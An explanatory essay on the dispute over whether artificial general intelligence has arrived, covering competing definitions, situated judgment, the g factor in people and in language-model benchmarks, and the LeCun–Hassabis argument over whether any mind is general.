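# General Intelligence, Context and Interpretation: What Critics of AGI Say Is Missing

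## What do people disagree about when they argue over artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with intelligence as broad as a person's. People disagree about whether such a machine must perform a wide range of tasks or be able to learn them, and about how well it must do either. These disagreements mattered little while AGI was a distant goal, but they have mattered more since 3 September 2026. That day OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that AGI "has arrived".

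Both claims were less definite than they sounded. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found no mention of that benchmark in Huang's September post. On an earnings call eleven days before the post, Huang had called such milestones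 "kind of senseless" (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*).

Critics answered within days. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* includes two more reactions. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the definitions. OpenAI has at times described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson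 asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he allowed that it was more or less here.

People who argue over artificial general intelligence disagree partly about what the term means, and an agreed definition could settle that part. Walsh doubts that Astra has general intelligence, whereas Johnson doubts that the term refers to anything definite enough for a system to have. An agreed definition might satisfy Johnson, but it would not answer Walsh. It would also not answer an older criticism from philosophers and cognitive scientists, who hold that intelligence always belongs to someone in a situation and that any definition in terms of tasks and scores leaves this out.

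### How the meaning slipped

According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. In 2001, researchers who did not know of Gubrud were looking for a book title. They had rejected "Real AI" when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the name stuck in 2002.

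What the group wanted was a way back to the field's original ambition. Computer scientists had just had a great success with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else, and some of them thought that their colleagues had settled for mastering one task at a time. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, where Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term less fondly, as a put-down of everyone who worked on narrower problems. (Some of those narrower problems, Bryson adds, later helped machine intelligence along.)

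Two changes followed. The first was that definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon be able to grease a car and handle office politics. A later proposal, often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, was that a machine should be able to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. But robots kept failing to turn doorknobs and do laundry. According to Mitchell, definitions of AGI then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and finally to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

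The other change was that "general" came to suggest "superhuman". Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who finds that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. The early AGI researchers expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they treated this as separate from generality. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

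### Breadth, level and learning

Breadth of ability is how many different kinds of things a system can do, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas observes that the first large language models were the reverse, since they could barely put a paragraph together but people could ask them about anything. He concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had already argued this in a 2023 essay, because the models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If "general" means only broad, this conclusion is hard to reject, and it would mean that AGI arrived some years before Brockman said it did.

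Researchers at Google DeepMind built the same distinction into a grading scheme in 2023. They sorted systems into narrow and general, and graded each on a scale that runs from no AI through "emerging", "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". They rated the ChatGPT of the time as emerging AGI, meaning it was somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scheme improves on a yes-or-no question, but it does not settle how many tasks, or which ones, make a system general. Scientific American reports that Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, regarded the choice of tasks as an open research problem. A system's breadth depends on that choice, since a system that seems general on a list of office tasks may seem less so if the list includes calming a frightened child.

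Performing a task is also different from being able to learn it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which is a standard of performance. (Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions, so the standard looks like a measurement but includes a value judgement.) A collection of separate hand-built programs, one for each job in the economy, would meet this standard even if none of them could learn anything, while an eight-year-old who can learn a great deal would fail it completely.

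Those who think learning is central to intelligence therefore look for different evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions and aims to measure how efficiently it acquires new skills. Astra did very well on it, but the foundation still declined to call it AGI. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, complains to Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole Internet to learn from, and should achieve more than people do with less reading. His objection would still apply if a system trained on that much data could do every job.

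In practice people mix the two standards. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and proposed to count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which requires a very high level of performance. Another is to master a new video game within hours, which requires quick learning but only a fairly ordinary level of performance. Others have tried to define generality with a formula. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued in public over whether any mind is general at all.

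### Two pictures of intelligence

Most of these definitions are based on a picture of intelligence as a single general ability that helps with many different tasks, rather than a collection of separate skills. Physical fitness is similar, since it helps with both rowing and climbing stairs. The picture has some support from psychology, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise in a number called the g factor. If intelligence is like this, there is no obvious reason why a machine could not have some of it, or as much as a person, or far more. Goertzel's remark about the human level makes sense only if something like this picture is right.

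The rival view is that intelligence is situated judgment. Its basic case is a person in the middle of a situation who has to see what matters and what to do about it. On this view, skill at tests is at best a by-product.

The remark "It's cold in here" illustrates the second picture. If a dinner guest says it to the host while glancing at the open window, it is a request to shut the window. From a tenant to a landlord in January, it is a complaint, and perhaps a step towards withholding the rent. If a technician says it to a colleague in a room full of computers, it is good news, because the cooling works. A patient who says it to a nurse on a warm ward may be reporting a fever. The words and their dictionary meanings are the same in every case. A thermometer could show whether the remark is true, but not what the guest wants the host to do.

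The context differs from case to case. It consists of the facts, purposes and customs of a situation that settle what a remark, an object or an action means. The open window is a fact, the guest's wish to be comfortable is a purpose, and it is a custom that guests hint, while tenants may make demands of a landlord. Interpretation is taking something to mean one thing rather than another in a given context. A host who shuts the window has interpreted the remark. A host who takes it as a comment on the mood at the table has also interpreted it, though possibly wrongly.

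The remark also comes from a point of view, a position from which things are perceived, located or valued. The example includes all three senses. Somebody feels the cold. The word "here" refers to a particular place only because the speaker is in it. And the cold is bad for the tenant and good for the technician because they want different things. Something can have a point of view in one sense but not in another. A security camera records a room from a particular location, but nothing in the room is good or bad for the camera.

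Defenders of general ability can reply that reading hints is a task like any other, and that a sufficiently able system will do it well, just as it does chemistry. Critics answer that judging what matters is different, because someone had to use that judgment to draw up the list of tasks. By the time a task appears in a benchmark, a person has decided what the problem is, what information belongs to it and what counts as success, and that may have been the hard part. The two sides therefore disagree about how well machines perform, and also about whether a long enough series of such tasks adds up to intelligence or already depends on it.

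### What a language model is, and what an agent is

The systems at issue in 2026 are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a formula with a huge number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training program checks which word did come next and shifts the values slightly to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to that word. This penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. After a vast number of these corrections, the software can use the network to produce text by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and running the network again. Developers usually then train the network further to follow instructions and use tools.

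Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting the next word is special, even though it sounds as narrow a task as chess, because doing it well requires knowing a good deal about the world as well as grammar. He suggests that a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity along with it. Musser notes, in setting out the argument, that these abilities can be separated in people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave their mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

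An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a description or picture of the current state, such as what is on a computer screen. The model outputs an action, such as a click or a search. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the output indicates that the job is finished. This loop lets Astra work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). In OpenAI's demonstration video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court.

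Engineers call everything in a model's current input its "context", which can cause confusion. If a user types only "it's cold in here", the model has those four words and whatever it learned in training about when people say such things. An agent connected to the thermostat, the calendar and last week's messages has much more to go on. One point on which the two pictures differ is whether more input of this kind ever amounts to being in the situation, or only to having a longer description of it.

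### Impossibility, concept and limitation

Objections to AGI come in three kinds, and different evidence bears on each. An impossibility objection is a claim that no machine, or at least no digital computer, could have general intelligence. The failures of present systems do not support it, since the next system may succeed, so it needs an argument based on what computers are or what intelligence is. A machine that did the supposedly impossible thing would count against it, provided the objector had named something observable. Some objectors instead grant that a machine might behave just as an intelligent person does, but deny that it would understand anything. No test result can count against that position, so it depends entirely on the argument about understanding.

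A concept objection is a claim that "general intelligence" does not name one well-defined thing. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can interfere with one another. Young children, for example, learn fast because their minds are changing fast, but this also makes them plan badly. A more capable model would not refute her claim, because it might just be good at many separate things. Relevant evidence would show whether abilities rise and fall together, in people and in machines, and whether rival definitions of AGI pick out the same systems. If she is right, "AGI has arrived" and "AGI is impossible" are both unclear rather than false. A critic who argues both that the concept is unclear and that AGI is impossible therefore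 needs to explain how the two claims fit together.

A limitation objection is a claim that present systems lack something that later machines might have. Examples are Bach's point about the amount of reading and Goertzel's report that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he could not have done himself. Tests of actual systems are the right evidence here if the objector has said clearly enough what is missing. Walsh's wager about the eight-year-old is easy to check, but it is hard to check whether a system has a creative spark. A good test result from last year may already have answered an objection that people still repeat.

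The same complaint can take all three forms. One critic may say that AI systems misread remarks like "it's cold in here." Another may say that reading such remarks well isn't a quantity, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine has as much of it as a person. A third may say that only a creature that can feel cold will ever know what the speaker meant. If a machine correctly read a thousand such remarks in a thousand different rooms, that would almost completely answer the first critic but have little effect on the second's argument. The third would want to know what "correctly read" means.

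## Do intelligence tests show a single general ability?

The case for intelligence as one general ability rests largely on the English psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people's results on different mental tests correlate positively. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 means they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation in people across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and also in dogs, deer and orangutans.

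Spearman thought a single cause, something like mental energy, explained the correlations between test scores, and he called it g. Almost all psychologists accept the correlations, but after more than a century they still disagree about the cause.

### How psychologists extract g

A psychologist who wants to measure g starts from a table that gives the correlation for every pair of tests. One common method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Suppose that a group takes three tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and that every pair correlates at 0.5. The psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The three tests play the same part in this table, so the best weights are equal, and each must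 be 1/√3 for their squares to add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum is then

(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2,

where the six 0.5s are the three correlations, each counted in both directions. The first component therefore has 2 of the 3 units of variance, or two thirds. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, its share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

Large percentages can be misleading because, by this formula, the first component would account for a third of the variance even in three completely unrelated tests. Fewer tests also give a larger share when the correlations are the same. With correlations of 0.5, the share is 67% for three tests and 54% for twelve.

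Spearman's method, factor analysis, gives a different figure. It treats each score as the sum of a part due to g and a part specific to that test. If every test correlates with g at λ, any two tests correlate with each other at λ². In the example, λ² is 0.5, so g accounts for half of the variance in each test rather than two thirds. When people take real tests, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance according to Ilić and Gignac, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60%.

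### The same table without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a table like this can arise without any general ability. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 processes, that each works better in some people than in others, and that how well one works is unrelated to how well the rest do. Each test draws on a random half of them. A vocabulary test and an arithmetic test then use 500 processes each and have about 250 in common. If a score is the sum of the processes used, the correlation between the two tests is about 250/500, or 0.5. Tests built this way reproduce the table from the example, and the first component again accounts for two thirds of the variance. With ten tests the correlations would still all be about 0.5, although only about one of the 1,000 processes would be used in all ten.

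Defenders of g can point out that it comes out nearly the same whichever tests a psychologist uses. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which separately constructed sets of tests gave g factors that correlated above 0.95. This agreement doesn't establish that the tests all measure one real thing, because Thomson's model predicts much the same result. In that model, the totals from two different sets of *k* tests correlate at about *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.95 for twenty tests, because each total is close to an average of all the processes.

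Another explanation, mutualism, comes from Han van der Maas and colleagues, who proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets more practice at reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. In their model an ability stops growing at a level that depends on its own potential and on the other abilities. With three abilities, the first ends at

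x₁ = K₁ + *m*(x₂ + x₃),

where the xs are the final levels, K₁ is the first ability's own potential and *m* is the strength of the help. The equations for the other two have the same form. If the three potentials are unrelated and equally variable, and *m* is 0.2, the abilities end up correlating at exactly 0.5. A psychologist who tested only adults could not tell this from Spearman's g.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a successor to Thomson's. It replaces his random draw with the claim that most tests involve some of the same executive processes, such as those that control attention, along with processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. No single process is needed for every test item. On this theory, g results from how people perform on tests rather than causing it, much as a price index summarises prices without setting them.

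Psychologists cannot choose between these explanations from one table of correlations, so they have looked at how abilities change. For *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, and it fitted the data better than a theory in which g drives both abilities. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019). They also ran a simulation to check that a data set of this size could have favoured the rival theories. These studies are good evidence that abilities help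 one another, but they cover only two abilities, and the correlations might also have some other source.

The sampling theories are harder to test. Thomson's theory implies that the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that such pure tests appear impossible to make. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) looked for a link between reasoning and several executive processes, such as suppressing a response and switching between tasks. It found a moderate link between reasoning and general processing speed, which would fit a single-cause theory just as well.

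Evidence about schooling does not settle the matter either. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* finds no sign that education acts on g directly, though it does affect narrower skills. Someone who thinks g is a cause will conclude that school does not improve general ability, while a mutualist will answer that only narrower skills exist for school to improve.

### Horsepower, and what g predicts

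The psychologist Steven Pinker compares g with horsepower, which is a real quantity that helps predict how a car will perform but is not a component of the engine. Pinker thinks g similarly sums up many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals, and is not itself a mechanism. If so, nobody could build an intelligent machine by finding out what g is and adding more of it.

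Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that g reflects a measurable feature of the mind. He told Scientific American that intelligence tests are snapshots of a culture's current values and living conditions. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes, which people a few hundred years ago could not have done, but this does not make the children more intelligent than those people were. This is a strong argument against comparing scores across centuries, and perhaps across species or machines. It is a weaker argument against the way psychologists normally use g, which is to compare people of the same time and place.

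Critics of g also have to consider how much it predicts. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. For job performance, the estimates have fallen. Psychologists long put its correlation with general mental ability at 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised this to 0.31, and a later analysis of studies from this century gave 0.22. The square of a correlation is the share of variance it accounts for, so by the two newer estimates, the tests account for about 5% to 10% of the variance in job performance. This makes them useful to an employer choosing among thousands of applicants, but they predict any one applicant's performance poorly.

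None of this shows that g is a single thing, because a good summary of many separate things can also predict performance. Horsepower is such a summary, and it predicts acceleration. In Thomson's imaginary mind, the average quality of a thousand separate processes would predict success at almost any job that used enough of them.

### General factors in AI models

The same methods work on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early attempt by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors in a sample of only 29 models. The *ADELE technical blog* lists these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

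Ilić and Gignac used far more models. In March 2024 they took scores for 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between the twelve tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They suggested some mundane reasons why the factor was so strong. Models don't get tired or nervous, some of the tests had thousands of questions, and none of the tests was spatial. They named the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence", because high scores might reflect what the models had absorbed in training rather than an ability to deal with anything new.

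Researchers have since repeated the exercise on newer models. Krakauer's study and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) use standard benchmarks. So does *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *CogBattery* (2026) instead uses tasks based on psychological tests for people.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
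|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% (first component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% (factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% (factor) |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 benchmarks | about 50% (first component) |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | tasks based on human tests | 39% (first component) |

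A general factor appears every time, but its size varies widely with the choice of tests. Krakauer's 90% comes from five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and even five unrelated benchmarks would have given at least 20%. The number of factors also depends on the tests. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2, is a statistical analysis of how 100 models answered more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety. But ten of the 16 benchmarks were included to measure safety, and Ai2 accepts that a different mix might have produced different dimensions.

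Even a strong general factor may reflect how companies make models more than what models are like inside. Unlike the people in a psychologist's sample, successive AI models are built to improve on earlier ones, so almost any two abilities will rise together in a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time explains part of the pattern but not most of it. Model size may also contribute. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of adjustable values in Ilić and Gignac's models, and the first component in *CogBattery* correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of that number. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. In Epoch AI's analysis, many scores were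 also missing, and the analyst filled the gaps from similar models, which assumes some of the regularity that the analyst then found.

Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months, but there were only seven models in each period, so a few unusual ones could account for the drop. Krakauer also finds that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, and takes this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. Some of those correlations may well be informative, but their average of −0.24 is not. Subtracting a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally makes each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation between benchmarks to about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

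The reason the scores go together matters for AGI, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. In the same way, the quality of a family's car, kitchen and holidays would correlate because rich families can afford all three, even though buying a better car doesn't improve the kitchen.

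Benchmark scores would look much the same whether they reflected one general ability or developers' choices to train many separate skills. Epoch AI finds a hint of the latter in a weak second component that mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 did well at tasks that require using a computer and less well at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic was then known to be working on. This evidence is thin because the component was barely larger than chance would produce. A better test is possible with machines than with people, because developers can give one of two identical models extra training in, say, chemistry and see whether it also gets better at reading maps.

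### A definition of AGI from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a theory of human intelligence that grew out of a century of factor analysis and underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general ability (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

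Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory: mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10%, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. They list no later models on the project's page, so these scores are not evidence for or against the claims companies made in September 2026.

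This definition is better than most because it specifies whom the machine has to match and at what. But the total is not a measure of g, because psychologists get the weights for g from correlations in their data, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues chose theirs and say that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise says that the human theory has independent support, but that the adaptation of the tests, the weights and the rule for certifying a system are choices made for AI.

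Averaging can also hide a disabling weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average. Strengths can make up for weaknesses in an ordinary mean, much less so in a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and hardly at all in a harmonic mean. Averaging over the whole range between the ordinary and the harmonic mean lowers GPT-5's score to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%. These figures depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with a thousandth would have given about 31%.

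Researchers also disagree about what counts as part of the system being tested. A model can make up for poor memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" that create an illusion of generality. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down. Factor analysis cannot settle this disagreement, because researchers have to decide what the system includes before they can score it.

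### From differences between people to a single machine

All the human evidence in this debate concerns differences between people, and a theory of those differences may not describe how any one mind works. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, conclude that AGI researchers cannot safely rely on the psychologists' concept of g. *Position* (2025) adds that the makers of a psychological test calibrate it on a particular human population. A question that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a language model, such as whether the answer was in its training data.

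Limited evidence suggests that categories of human ability fit AI models badly. Ilić and Gignac expected their twelve tests to form four groups based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but a statistical model with those groups gave no interpretable result. Apart from the general factor, they found only one group, which mixed knowledge with reading. In *CogBattery*, AI models' scores on tests that human psychology groups together correlated no more closely than their scores on tests from different groups. The human comparison group showed some of the expected grouping, but the difference between people and AI models was small enough that it could be due to chance.

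A general factor across models also doesn't show that any one of them has general intelligence. Chess programs that are strong in the opening are probably also strong in the endgame, so a statistician could extract a general factor from their results, even though the programs can only play chess. Ilić and Gignac point out that in people the general factor appears at every level of ability. If AGI required only that abilities correlate across a population of models, the weak models of early 2024 would already have qualified.

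So the correlations between test scores limit Alison Gopnik's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, but they do not refute it. If abilities generally interfered with one another, the correlations would not be nearly all positive. But reliable correlations do not establish that a single general ability exists, and the work on mutualism and overlapping processes supports this weaker version of her claim.

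Another limit of factor analysis is that it can detect an ability only if people differ in it, and this matters for the idea of situated judgment. If everyone had exactly the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to any correlation and would not appear in the theory, although nobody could think without it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this with questions about common sense, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. These count for 2 points out of 100, and GPT-4 already had both. But when a guest looks at the open window and says that it's cold, almost any adult host knows what the guest wants. The makers of intelligence tests have little reason to ask about this, because a question that almost everyone gets right does little to help rank people.

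## Can any mind be general across all tasks?

Intelligence tests also don't measure abilities that everyone lacks. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks people lack almost all the abilities a mind could have. On a podcast in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he called general intelligence "complete BS" and people's sense of being general an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported.

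Two months later LeCun co-wrote a fuller version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper traces the belief that people are general to two ideas. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can specialise in anything, from surgery to plumbing. The paper argues that both ideas are circular, because anyone who defines generality as the range of human abilities will conclude that humans are general.

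### The chess champion and the blind spot

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard, and they conclude that humans in general are bad at the game. LeCun's explanation is that a player who chooses moves by search has to keep track of a branching tree of possible continuations, and people cannot remember enough of it.

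This example concerns level of skill rather than breadth, and a mind could be mediocre at everything and still be general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a similar point about machines, arguing that isolated errors do not show that a system lacks general intelligence, or even outstanding general intelligence. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example, since bats do it superbly and most people cannot do it at all. Hassabis is more impressed that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

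Goldfeder and colleagues say people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Each eye has a literal blind spot, a patch of retina with no light receptors, but nobody sees a hole there because the brain fills it in. Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, similarly suggests that AI looks uneven and people do not because people have made themselves the standard. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of generality. But a mind without blind spots would have the same feeling, so the argument needs independent evidence that the gaps are large.

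As evidence, Goldfeder and colleagues point to the number of possible functions, of which they say a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction. A function here is any rule that gives an answer for every possible input. Objects with three yes-or-no features come in 8 kinds, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort those kinds into two groups. Ten features give 1,024 kinds and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them, a number with 309 digits. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ kinds, and storing one arbitrary way of sorting them would take about 10³⁰ bits. A memory of *M* bits has only 2^*M* possible states, so it can represent at most that many functions, and any realistic brain can represent almost none of the possible functions.

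The count is correct, but it applies equally to any computer anyone could build. Nearly all the missing functions are also patternless, meaning that no rule describes them much more briefly than a full list of their answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that at most one in 512 random strings of bits has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Someone who cannot hold such a function in mind has only failed to memorise a list, since the function contains nothing to understand. A more worrying gap would be a function with a short rule that people cannot find. For example, the output of a good cipher looks random, although a short program with the right key can continue it perfectly. Nobody knows how many useful patterns of this sort people overlook, and counting functions does not help to find out.

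### General or universal?

Hassabis says that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it meets. But he regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Goldfeder and colleagues use "universal intelligence" to mean the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to learn anything computable in principle.

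They answer that people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they think is far from obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. A person with pencil and paper could in theory run a chess program by hand. But if the program examined a million positions for each move, and each position took the person a minute, a single move would take nearly two years.

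Hassabis's standard is also too easy to meet. An old desktop computer is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the science blog 4gravitons, points out that existing computers already have this ability, so it cannot be what people who pursue AGI want. They want a machine that finds the right program for itself, and being able to run any program does not guarantee that.

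Both sides think that finite minds specialise, but they disagree about whether "general" is a good word for a mind that has specialised in the problems of its own world. Whether one mind can handle many of those problems is a separate question, and both sides use the same theorem to argue about it.

### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, is often taken to mean that no learning method is better than any other. A small case shows how it works. Three doors in a corridor are each locked or unlocked. A visitor tries the first, finds it locked, and has to guess about the other two. There are four possibilities:

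| The other two doors | Correct if the visitor guesses "both locked" | Equal weights | Weights if doors tend to be alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked, locked | 2 of 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| locked, unlocked | 1 of 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| unlocked, locked | 1 of 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| unlocked, unlocked | 0 of 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

If the four cases are weighted equally, the visitor gets an average of (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1 of the 2 doors right. Every other guess has the same average, because each gets both doors right in one case, one door right in two cases and neither right in one. The visitor has therefore learned nothing about the other doors from trying the first.

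With the weights in the last column, guessing "the same again" gets an expected share of

(1/2 × 1) + (1/6 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 0) = 2/3

of the doors right, while guessing the opposite gets only 1/3. If the weight of 1/2 belonged to the last row instead, the two results would be reversed.

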